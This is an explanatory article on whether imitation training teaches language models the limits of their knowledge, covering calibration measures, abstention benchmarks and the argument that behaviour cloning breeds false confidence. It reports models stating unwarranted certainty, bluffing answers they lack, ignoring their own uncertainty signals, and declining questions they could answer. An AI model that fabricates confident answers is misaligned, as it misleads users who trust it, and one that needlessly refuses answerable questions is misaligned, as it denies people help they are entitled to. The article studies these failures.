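# Imitation training and whether it teaches AI models the limits of their knowledge

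## What it means for a model to know its limits, and how this is measured

Imitation training, also called behaviour cloning, trains an AI model to give high probability to what a demonstrator, either a person or another model, did or said in each situation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from this kind of training on books, web pages, computer code and specially written answers. The people who wrote that material did not know the same things as the model that copies them. Researchers disagree about whether copying their text gives a model a dependable sense of what it does not know, partly because "knowing one's limits" has several meanings, each measured differently.

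In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one shows low confidence on the answers it gets wrong, a doctor or lawyer can check those answers. If the other sounds equally sure throughout, its errors look just like its correct answers. They also found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. The evidence on calibration therefore comes mainly from separate research papers.

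### How developers build a language model, and which stages are imitation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the three typical stages of training such a model: text prediction, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

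In the prediction stage, or pretraining, the developer takes an enormous collection of text and adjusts the model so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The quantity that training lowers is the loss:

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text up to position $t$, $a_t$ is the token that the author wrote there, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to that token. A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that this training is behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss, with the text's author as the demonstrator. This stage produces a base model.

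Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, usually a request paired with a good reply. The loss is the same as in pretraining, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) even calls the two stages no different. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of later-stage training, a model learns the format, phrasing and general shape of a good answer from a few thousand examples.

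Unlike imitation training, reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to demonstrate a right answer. The model writes its own replies, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the best-known version, in which a second model learns from people's preferences to predict a score, and the language model then learns to write replies with higher predicted scores. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer instead.

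*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a training process that outsiders can examine in full, because the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released the data and intermediate versions for every stage. The team trained its base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning followed. Training the largest of the original reasoning models took about 56 days, including about 47 for the base stages.

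In real pipelines, the training stages also overlap. The Olmo team's 100-billion-token mix already contained instructions and step-by-step reasoning, so the base model had seen more than ordinary text. The fine-tuning data included machine-generated demonstrations. Preference tuning makes the better of two replies more likely relative to the worse, which adds a judgement that plain imitation lacks. The behaviour of a finished chatbot is therefore poor evidence about imitation alone, and comparisons of the same model before and after a given stage provide much better evidence.

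The imitation loss compares the model's prediction with the demonstrator's next token. It contains no term for whether the model has the knowledge behind that token. If imitation gives a model a sense of its limits, it does so as a by-product, and researchers have looked for this sense in four places.

### Four places where knowledge of limits can show

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. One place to look is the probabilities of the next word. In a multiple-choice test, the probability on the chosen letter serves directly as a confidence. For a free answer $y$ to a question $x$, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens:

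$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root before comparing answers of different lengths. A harder problem is that the probability is split among answers that mean the same thing, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

Measuring the spread of sampled answers avoids this problem. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many replies to the same question and use a strong second model to reduce each to a short answer. The share of replies with the most common meaning is the semantic confidence. If 14 of 20 replies amount to Canberra, it is 0.70. The spread can also be expressed as entropy, $H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of replies with meaning $k$; it is zero when all replies agree and grows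 as they scatter. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes grouping two answers together if each implies the other. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, instead check whether five differently worded prompts about the same fact lead to the same answer.

Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I am 80% sure". Users of commercial models often have no other indication of how certain the model is. Stated confidence changes with the wording of the request, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that it does not separate whether the model registers its uncertainty internally from whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately.

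Finally, a model can show that it knows its limits through its conduct. It can abstain, hedge, ask the user for a missing detail, or look the answer up. When it works as an agent, using software tools with little supervision, its conduct is what has consequences.

These four can give different results. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared three of them on the same questions. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in a separate step. Later, each model saw its own answer again and had to commit to it or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran scored each signal by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, while confidence on a ten-step verbal scale scored between 0.53 and 0.65. The verbal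 ratings did better at predicting whether the model would later keep its answer. On a set of hard exam questions, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, so its stated confidence carried almost no information.

Small models show the same split between stated confidence and internal activity even more clearly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A simple classifier that reads their internal activity can still separate right answers from wrong ones, with scores of about 0.6 to 0.8.

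Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models' decisions to answer or abstain did not match their stated confidence. They told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, up to 100 times what they would gain for a right one, and let them abstain without penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the models kept answering nearly everything. Their stated confidence was also poorly calibrated. GPT-5-mini's averaged 67%, with a gap of 58 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Even so, when the researchers applied the best decision rule to those same stated numbers, GPT-5-mini's average score under heavy penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, which shows that the numbers contained information the model had not used when deciding whether to answer.

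That result does not hold in every setting. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain and told them it was better to be safe than sorry. The models abstained more often when their confidence, measured beforehand from token probabilities, was lower. The researchers then strengthened or weakened an internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B by adding a fixed pattern to its activity. The model abstained less when the signal was strengthened and more when it was weakened. A listed option and a plain instruction are easier to follow than a penalty from which the model must work out its own cut-off, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so their finding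 applies to models that already abstain reasonably often.

Researchers have not settled which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists conflicting findings. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples, Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) favored agreement among sampled answers. The paper also shows that the choice of measuring procedure can reverse the ranking even when the answers are identical. Anyone claiming that a model "knows what it doesn't know" therefore has to name the signal and the measuring procedure.

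### Calibration

Take three models that each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right.

- Model A gives a confidence of 70% every time.
- Model B gives 95% on 60 questions, of which it gets 57 right, and 32.5% on the other 40, of which it gets 13 right.
- Model C gives 95% every time.

A ranking by accuracy would place them level. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and frequency. Among the answers to which a calibrated model gives confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right:

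$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Model A meets this condition because 70% of its answers are right. Model B also meets it, because 57 out of 60 is 95% and 13 out of 40 is 32.5%. Model C does not meet it. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which groups answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Model A has a single point on the diagonal, at 0.70. Model B has two points on the diagonal, at 0.325 and 0.95. Model C has one point well below the diagonal, at a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.70.

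Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the picture into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Models A and B score 0, and C scores 0.25.

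ECE's value depends on the bins, which researchers choose differently. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten of equal width, while Kissling and colleagues use twenty that each hold the same number of answers. Within a bin, overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. A more serious weakness is that A gets a perfect score even though its confidence doesn't help a user decide which 30 answers to distrust. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the same warning about averages, so it reports other measures alongside ECE.

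### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Model A's confidence is 0.3 away from the outcome on its 70 right answers and 0.7 away on its 30 wrong ones, so its score is $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Model B scores about 0.116 and Model C about 0.27. B ranks ahead of A on the Brier score, but not on ECE.

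It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) calls it strictly proper, because no other report does equally well. The reason takes one line of algebra. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected score is

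$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term vanishes only when $p = q$. Exaggeration can only cost points.

The unsquared distance lacks this property. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it scores best by claiming certainty. The logarithmic loss used in imitation training is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it scores the probability the model assigns to the demonstrator's next token, not the probability that the model's answer is right.

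When all the answers in a group share the same confidence, the algebra above splits the whole Brier score into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 + \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)$$

The left-hand sum measures miscalibration. The right-hand sum, which statisticians call refinement, gets smaller as the model sorts its answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Model C's 0.2725 consists of 0.0625 for miscalibration and 0.21 for lack of sorting. Model A has the same 0.21 for lack of sorting, but zero miscalibration.

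Kissling and colleagues tested models' recall of facts such as a person's place of death, and their results include a case where calibration error and Brier score favor different confidence measures. Lower is better on both. For XLM-RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in blanks, confidence based on the entropy of its answers across rephrasings had a calibration error of 0.104, against 0.274 for confidence based on average probability. But the entropy-based measure had the worse Brier score, 0.246 against 0.225. A model that always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25, so the entropy-based measure was barely better than no information.

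Brier scores can mislead when models differ in accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.0475, even if it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The comparison between A, B and C is fair because all three have the same accuracy.

### Discrimination and the risk-coverage curve

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and it has a simple reading:

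$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(\hat{s}(x^+) > \hat{s}(x^-)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the confidence, $x^+$ is a randomly chosen question that the model got right, and $x^-$ is a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one.

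Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. For model B, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,539 pairs, equal confidence in 522, and lower confidence in 39. Counting ties as half gives B a score of 0.86. For A and C, every pair is a tie, so both score 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If B reported 99% and 98% instead of 95% and 32.5%, its AUROC would still be 0.86, but its calibration would be much worse. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this as a reason to prefer AUROC, because stated confidence is often poorly scaled and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. But the actual number matters to a user who acts on a reported confidence of 99%.

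Real models' confidences often rank answers usefully but are poorly calibrated. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model generally rose with its token confidence, yet its ECE was 0.318 and many wrong answers had confidence above 0.8. A developer can correct much of this miscalibration by rescaling the confidences using a separate set of questions, as Kumaran, Daw and their co-authors did with token probabilities. Rescaling would also turn model C into model A, but it could not turn A into B, because A's confidences are all the same.

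The risk-coverage curve shows what discrimination is worth in use. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and let the model answer only when its confidence reaches it. Coverage is the share of questions it then answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{Coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[p_i \geq \tau]}{N}, \qquad \text{Risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[p_i \geq \tau]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[p_i \geq \tau]}$$

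Moving the threshold traces the curve. Model B can answer 60 questions with a 5% error rate, or all 100 with a 30% error rate. Models A and C have no way to choose which questions to skip, and dropping 40 at random would still leave about 30% of the remaining answers wrong. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists this area among the standard measures. Wang and colleagues instead plot accuracy against the share of questions rejected.

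| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.116 | 0.27 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| Error rate when answering 60 questions | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Area under risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Some tests use only a yes-or-no judgement. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compares a model's judgement of whether it has the knowledge to answer with whether it answers correctly, and counts the judgement as accurate when the two agree. If each of the three models said "yes" whenever its confidence was above 50%, B would be accurate on 84 questions and A and C on 70. A model can score 70 here without any self-knowledge, so this kind of score means little without the model's plain accuracy for comparison.

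### Questions nobody can answer and questions this model cannot answer

A model that replies "I don't know" to "Is there life elsewhere in the universe?" has recognised a kind of question, one with no known answer. If it gives the same reply to "Who was the mayor of Ghent in 1931?", it has made a judgement about its own memory, because that question has a known answer, which a given model may or may not have retained.

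Much of the evidence on self-knowledge concerns only what kind of question a model is asked. The standard example is SelfAware, a test set that Yin and colleagues published in 2023. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes how they made it. They collected 2,858 candidate questions from online question-and-answer sites and kept the 1,032 that three annotators unanimously judged unanswerable. These included questions without a scientific consensus, speculation about the future, matters of taste and philosophical puzzles. They then added 2,337 answerable questions from existing quiz and reading-comprehension sets, choosing ones close in meaning to the unanswerable questions.

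*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that spotting unanswerable questions takes reading comprehension, not self-awareness. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) supports this objection with measurements. A classifier that reads a model's internal activity can separate SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 to 0.99, but a method that uses only the surface of the questions, without any model, does almost as well. The SelfAware classifier's score fell to 0.76 on ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries, and a classifier trained on those questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. This check, run on one small model, suggests that something beyond wording does carry over between the two sets of questions, though much less than the scores of 0.97 to 0.99 imply.

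Success on questions that nobody can answer is weak evidence about what a particular model knows, for two reasons. The correct response is the same for every model, so a model can produce it by following a fixed rule about topics and phrasing. The people whose text the model copies also don't know the answer and write that nobody does, so plain imitation yields the right reply without any reference to the model's own knowledge.

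A test of the model's own limits needs questions that have answers, and labels that change from one model to the next. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) moves toward such a test with questions about obscure facts, events after a model's training data end, and values withheld from a document given to the model. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for focusing on the type of question rather than on why a particular model cannot answer it.

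The distinction also limits what larger studies can show. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets covering unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective matters and outdated information. They found that training models to reason step by step reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. Most of those categories describe defects in the question, so the finding is mainly about models failing to notice or act on such defects. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but still give an answer, which is another case of models not acting on their internal signals.

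The two cases also call for different responses. Searching the web will often help when the model lacks the answer, but not when the question has none. Wen and colleagues treat answerability, the model's confidence and human values as three distinct reasons to abstain. An evaluation of knowledge has to exclude refusals of dangerous requests, which are made on grounds of harm.

### Why wrongful abstention counts as well as error

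A model that declines every question makes no errors, and it would rank first on some common scores. *Abstain-R1* reports only the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, where constant refusal gets 100%. Zhang and colleagues include a "truthfulness" score, the share of replies that are either correct or abstentions. Constant refusal also gets 100% on this score, but they report it with other measures that penalize needless refusal.

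Wen and colleagues set out the full bookkeeping as a table of five counts:

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model should answer | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ |
| Question the model should decline | – | $N_4$ | $N_5$ |

The over-abstention rate is the share of the questions it should answer that the model declined, $N_3/(N_1+N_2+N_3)$. Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were appropriate, $N_5/(N_3+N_5)$. Effective reliability subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by $N$, the total number of questions:

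$$\text{Effective reliability} = \frac{N_1 - (N_2 + N_4)}{N}$$

Model B scores 0.40 on effective reliability if it answers every question, and 0.54 if it declines the 40 on which it has low confidence. If Model A is told to answer only when its confidence is above 75%, it declines every question and scores 0.

The table can mislead when the subject is a model's own knowledge. Of the 40 questions B declined, it would have answered 27 incorrectly, so it was right to abstain on those, and it would have answered the other 13 correctly. Human annotators would mark all 40 abstentions as wrongful, because all 100 questions in the example have answers. To separate the sound abstentions from the wrongful ones, evaluators have to find out what the model would have answered.

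Zhang and colleagues did this with the Llama model. They took questions to which it had replied "I don't know", sampled more replies to each, and checked the ones that contained an answer. For many questions, most of these answers were wrong, which supports the abstention. For some, more than half were right, and for a few nearly all were, so the model had declined questions it could usually answer.

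*Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) gives an example from models trained to recognise their limits. When asked about the passenger capacity of a particular family of Singapore Airlines aircraft, several of these models answered that it was unknown, while a model trained by another method gave the correct figure of 335. Prompting can have the same side effect. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), asking models to reason step by step made them decline more of the unanswerable questions in an under-represented subject area, but often more of the answerable ones too.

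## The argument that copying someone who knows more, or less, produces false confidence

People who write without hedging that Canberra is the capital of Australia usually know that it is. A model that copies them learns both the answer and the assured wording, and it may keep the wording even when it has not retained the fact. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, posted by December 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, turns this observation into a general argument about imitation. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to chatbots in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. Goldberg (2023) wrote out Schulman's argument the same month and added to it in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

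### The steps of the argument

The Alignment Forum post reasons in four steps:

1. The demonstrator acts on some knowledge, $h$, that the model lacks. It may be a fact, something the demonstrator can see, or something that happened before the recorded text begins.
2. Because the model cannot see $h$, training moves it towards the average of what demonstrators do, with each possible $h$ weighted by how likely it is in that context.
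3. Drawing a reply from that average amounts to guessing $h$ and then replying as if one had observed it.
4. People who have observed $h$ write with the confidence of people who have observed it, so the model does too.

If $x$ is a reply and all probabilities are conditional on the text so far, the average is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The averaging follows from the imitation loss. If demonstrators give reply $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and the model gives it $\pi(x)$, the expected loss is

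$$-\sum_x P(x)\log \pi(x) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)$$

The entropy $H(P)$ does not depend on the model, and the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, is zero only when $\pi$ equals $P$. The best imitator therefore reproduces the average exactly. Sampling from this average gives the same replies, in the same proportions, as first drawing an $h$ with probability $P(h)$ and then drawing a reply from $P(x \mid h)$. The equivalence concerns only the outputs, so the model need not follow these two steps internally.

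In the post's example, the demonstrator has more common sense than the model and so rarely needs to ask about everyday matters. The model learns to ask just as rarely, fills in what it doesn't know from its own expectations, and carries on as if it had been told. For safety, a model that lacks information should instead ask for it or look it up. The post cites the fabrications of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as evidence, but this evidence is weak because a model can produce false statements for many reasons, including errors in its training text.

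Schulman's version of the argument concerns supervised fine-tuning. According to The Decoder, an online magazine about AI, he described a language model as holding a kind of graph of facts from its training data, and fine-tuning as learning how to turn those facts into replies. Suppose one fine-tuning example asks what genre *Star Wars* is and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already holds that fact learns to report what it knows. Suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model never learned that the film is called *Solo*, it learns to answer without knowing, even though the answer in the example is correct.

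Goldberg explains that the people who write the examples cannot avoid the harmful ones because they don't know which facts the model holds. If the model only memorises an unfamiliar question and its answer, he considers this harmless but not very useful, because developers want fine-tuning to carry over to new questions. He argues that if it does carry over, the model has learned to make things up, and so "supervised training teaches the model to lie." He restricts the claim to questions that the model must answer from memory. He exempts tasks such as summarising a supplied text, which contains the answer, and creative writing, where there is no fact to get wrong.

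The averaging result is a theorem about a model that has reached the lowest possible loss, and it holds for any amount of data. Goldberg writes that his argument "provably holds", but it depends on what a model generalises from a limited set of examples, and he gives no proof of that. Readers dispute this point in the comments under his essay. One argues that fine-tuning all of a model's weights can store the new fact itself, so the model does not learn to bluff. Another notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported fewer fabrications after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. Later fine-tuning experiments test the claim more directly.

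### One hundred questions

Suppose a demonstrator faces 100 questions, answers 90 correctly and replies "I don't know" to the other 10. The model knows the answers to 60. For each of the remaining 40, it has four candidate answers that seem equally likely, one of which is correct. The 10 questions the demonstrator can't answer are spread evenly across those the model can answer and those it can't, so nothing about a question helps the model predict whether it is one of the 10.

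The best imitator then gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.10 on every question. Where the model knows the answer, that answer gets the other 0.90. Where it doesn't, the four candidates share the 0.90 and get 0.225 each. If the model draws its replies at random from these probabilities, the expected results are:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions the model knows | 54 | 0 | 6 |
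| 40 questions it does not know | 9 | 27 | 4 |
| All 100 questions | 63 | 27 | 10 |

The model abstains as often as the demonstrator did, but its 10% rate is the same whether or not it knows the answer. Six of its ten abstentions are on facts it knows. The demonstrator's answers were all right, so a user who has learned to trust their tone will also trust the model's 90 answers, only 70% of which are right. A model that answered only what it knew would get 60 right and none wrong. Its effective reliability (right minus wrong) would be 0.60, compared with 0.36 for the imitator.

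The model's uncertainty still shows in the spread of its replies, which have an entropy of about 0.33 on a question it knows and 1.57 on one it doesn't. If someone asks the second question twenty times, the answers will scatter. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves more generally that an averaged distribution has at least as much entropy as its component distributions have on average. The false confidence is in the wording of each reply and in the model's failure to abstain, while its token probabilities and semantic confidence can still be sound. The post calls the failure silent, which is true of a single reply, but repeated sampling can reveal it.

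The results also depend on how the system picks a reply. Many systems can output the most likely reply instead of drawing one at random. With four candidates, each has a probability of 0.225, higher than the 0.10 for "I don't know", so the model never abstains. With twenty candidates, each has a probability of only 0.045, so the model says "I don't know" to all 40 questions that it can't answer.

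| Candidates per unknown answer | How the system picks a reply | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | At random from the probabilities | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| 4 | Likeliest reply | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | At random from the probabilities | 56 | 34 | 10 |
| 20 | Likeliest reply | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The last row is perfect behaviour from a pure imitator. It depends on how often the demonstrator abstains. If that rate is $a$ and the model has $k$ equally likely candidates, "I don't know" is the likeliest reply when

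$$k > \frac{1-a}{a}$$

That means more than 9 candidates for a demonstrator who abstains on 10% of questions, and more than 99 for one who abstains on 1%. If every fine-tuning example contains an answer, as in Goldberg's case, $a$ is zero and no number of candidates is enough. The arithmetic is only a guide, because real systems pick one token at a time and different wordings of an admission ("no idea", "I'm not sure") divide its probability. But it does show that we cannot predict how often a deployed system will bluff from the averaging result alone.

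### When the model knows more than the demonstrator

A model that copies someone who knows less learns to decline questions it could answer. Suppose the demonstrator knows 50 of the 100 answers and admits not knowing the rest, while the model knows 90. If the demonstrator's gaps are again spread evenly, the model declines 50 questions, including 45 it could have answered. A large model has read far more than any one author, so this may be the more common case for well-documented public facts.

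Imitating someone who knows less is less dangerous, according to the post. The model may gather information it doesn't need and then discard it to decide as the person would. That wastes effort and can lead developers to underestimate what the model can do. One model can also make both mistakes in different subjects.

Both mistakes can arise when the demonstrator is another AI model. Around the time of Schulman's talk, developers were training small public models on ChatGPT's replies. Schulman predicted that a small model with fewer facts would learn from this to fabricate more often. Goldberg added that it may also learn to abstain on questions it could answer but ChatGPT could not.

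### When only their skill differs

Two agents with the same information can differ in what they can work out from it. The post describes a hypothetical task in which using a calculator carries a small penalty. A person who reliably multiplies two-digit numbers in their head will skip the calculator for $47 \times 86$. A model that imitates this person but is worse at mental arithmetic will also skip it and write down a guess. When the person does use the calculator, a model that is better at mental arithmetic will copy them and incur the penalty for help it doesn't need.

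Because the two numbers determine the product, an imitator with unlimited computing power would have nothing to average over. The missing $h$ is the result of a calculation that the model cannot perform reliably, so more background information would not help.

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, which comes from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, gives an example of imitation failing when abilities differ. A person stacks blocks 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot can stack them only slowly, in 10 seconds, but can knock them over just as the person does. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. The person wants the robot to succeed slowly, but slow success never occurs in the demonstrations. "I don't know" can also be missing from demonstrations. If the demonstrators never needed to say it, copying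 them closely doesn't train a model to say it.

### The imitation gap

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), Weihs, Jain and colleagues proved the averaging result for agents that move around simulated environments. They use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between a teacher's behaviour and that of a student with less information.

Their clearest example has four doors. Door 1 always gives a reward of 1, but it opens with a fixed code that the student can learn only by trial and error. One of the other three doors gives a reward of 2 and the other two give $-2$, and the good door changes at random each time. The teacher knows which door is good and always chooses it. A student that copies the teacher learns to pick one of the three doors at random, for an average reward of $-2/3$. The best policy without the teacher's knowledge is to enter the code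 at door 1, which the teacher never demonstrates. For a chatbot, the equivalent of using door 1 would be looking the answer up or asking the user.

Weihs and colleagues also measured how performance depends on the size of the gap. They used behaviour cloning to train students to find a goal in a grid where they could see only a limited distance. The teachers could see different distances, and the training was repeated 25 times for each pairing of student and teacher. Students whose teachers saw as far as they did came close to the best possible performance. Students did much worse when their teachers could see even slightly farther, although the largest gaps did not always give the worst results. These were navigation tasks, and Weihs and colleagues call for tests on language.

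Self-distillation has since provided such tests. In this method, the same language model acts as both teacher and student, but the teacher also sees something the student does not, such as the worked solution to a problem. Because the two have identical skills, any difference between them comes from information alone. Robert and Qader (2026) review this work in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. They connect it to the earlier research on imitation gaps and observe that most self-distillation papers have missed the link.

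*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) derives the loss that remains once the student has learned all it can. This remainder is the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden material, or how much the hidden material reveals about the token. In the 100-question example, it is the full 1.57 for a question the model doesn't know, because someone who could see $h$ could predict the demonstrator's reply exactly. *DemoPSD* (2026) adds that the remainder persists however capable the student is.

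In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model expressed doubt with and without access to a solution. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong and counted ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" in its working. The model used about 183 of these words per problem when unaided and about 9 when it could see a full solution.

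They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct solutions, either all unaided or all assured. Training on the unaided solutions barely changed accuracy. Training on the assured solutions cut accuracy from 55% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 92% to 66% on the broader MATH500 set. The model had copied the manner of someone who could see the answer, which made it worse at solving problems when it couldn't see the answer itself. This is the mechanism that the Alignment Forum post describes, but the comparison is limited. The assured solutions were also about six times shorter, so it is hard to tell whether losing the doubt or losing the working lowered accuracy. The ten words also track hesitation during a calculation rather than calibration about the result. The effect varies by subject too. In chemistry, a related form of self-distillation shortened replies and improved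 scores.

### Taking one's own words as evidence

In a conversation, a model also reads what it has already written. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can make a model confident in its own guess. In the paper's example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

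The model's predictions are correct when the expert chooses the box. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of ½, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts a prize with certainty. When the model makes the choice itself, it picks box 1 at random, then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still ½. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

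If $\theta$ is the location of the prize and $a$ is the chosen box, the mistaken update and the correct one are

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

The "do" marks the choice as an intervention, meaning that the model made it without knowing $\theta$. The choice is therefore no evidence of where the prize is, and the model should learn only from what it finds in the box.

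The same thing can happen in the 100-question example if the model guesses at one of the 40 answers it doesn't know and the user asks whether it is sure. Everything the demonstrator answered was right, so an imitator predicts that the writer of the answer will say yes, even though its guess has a 25% chance of being right.

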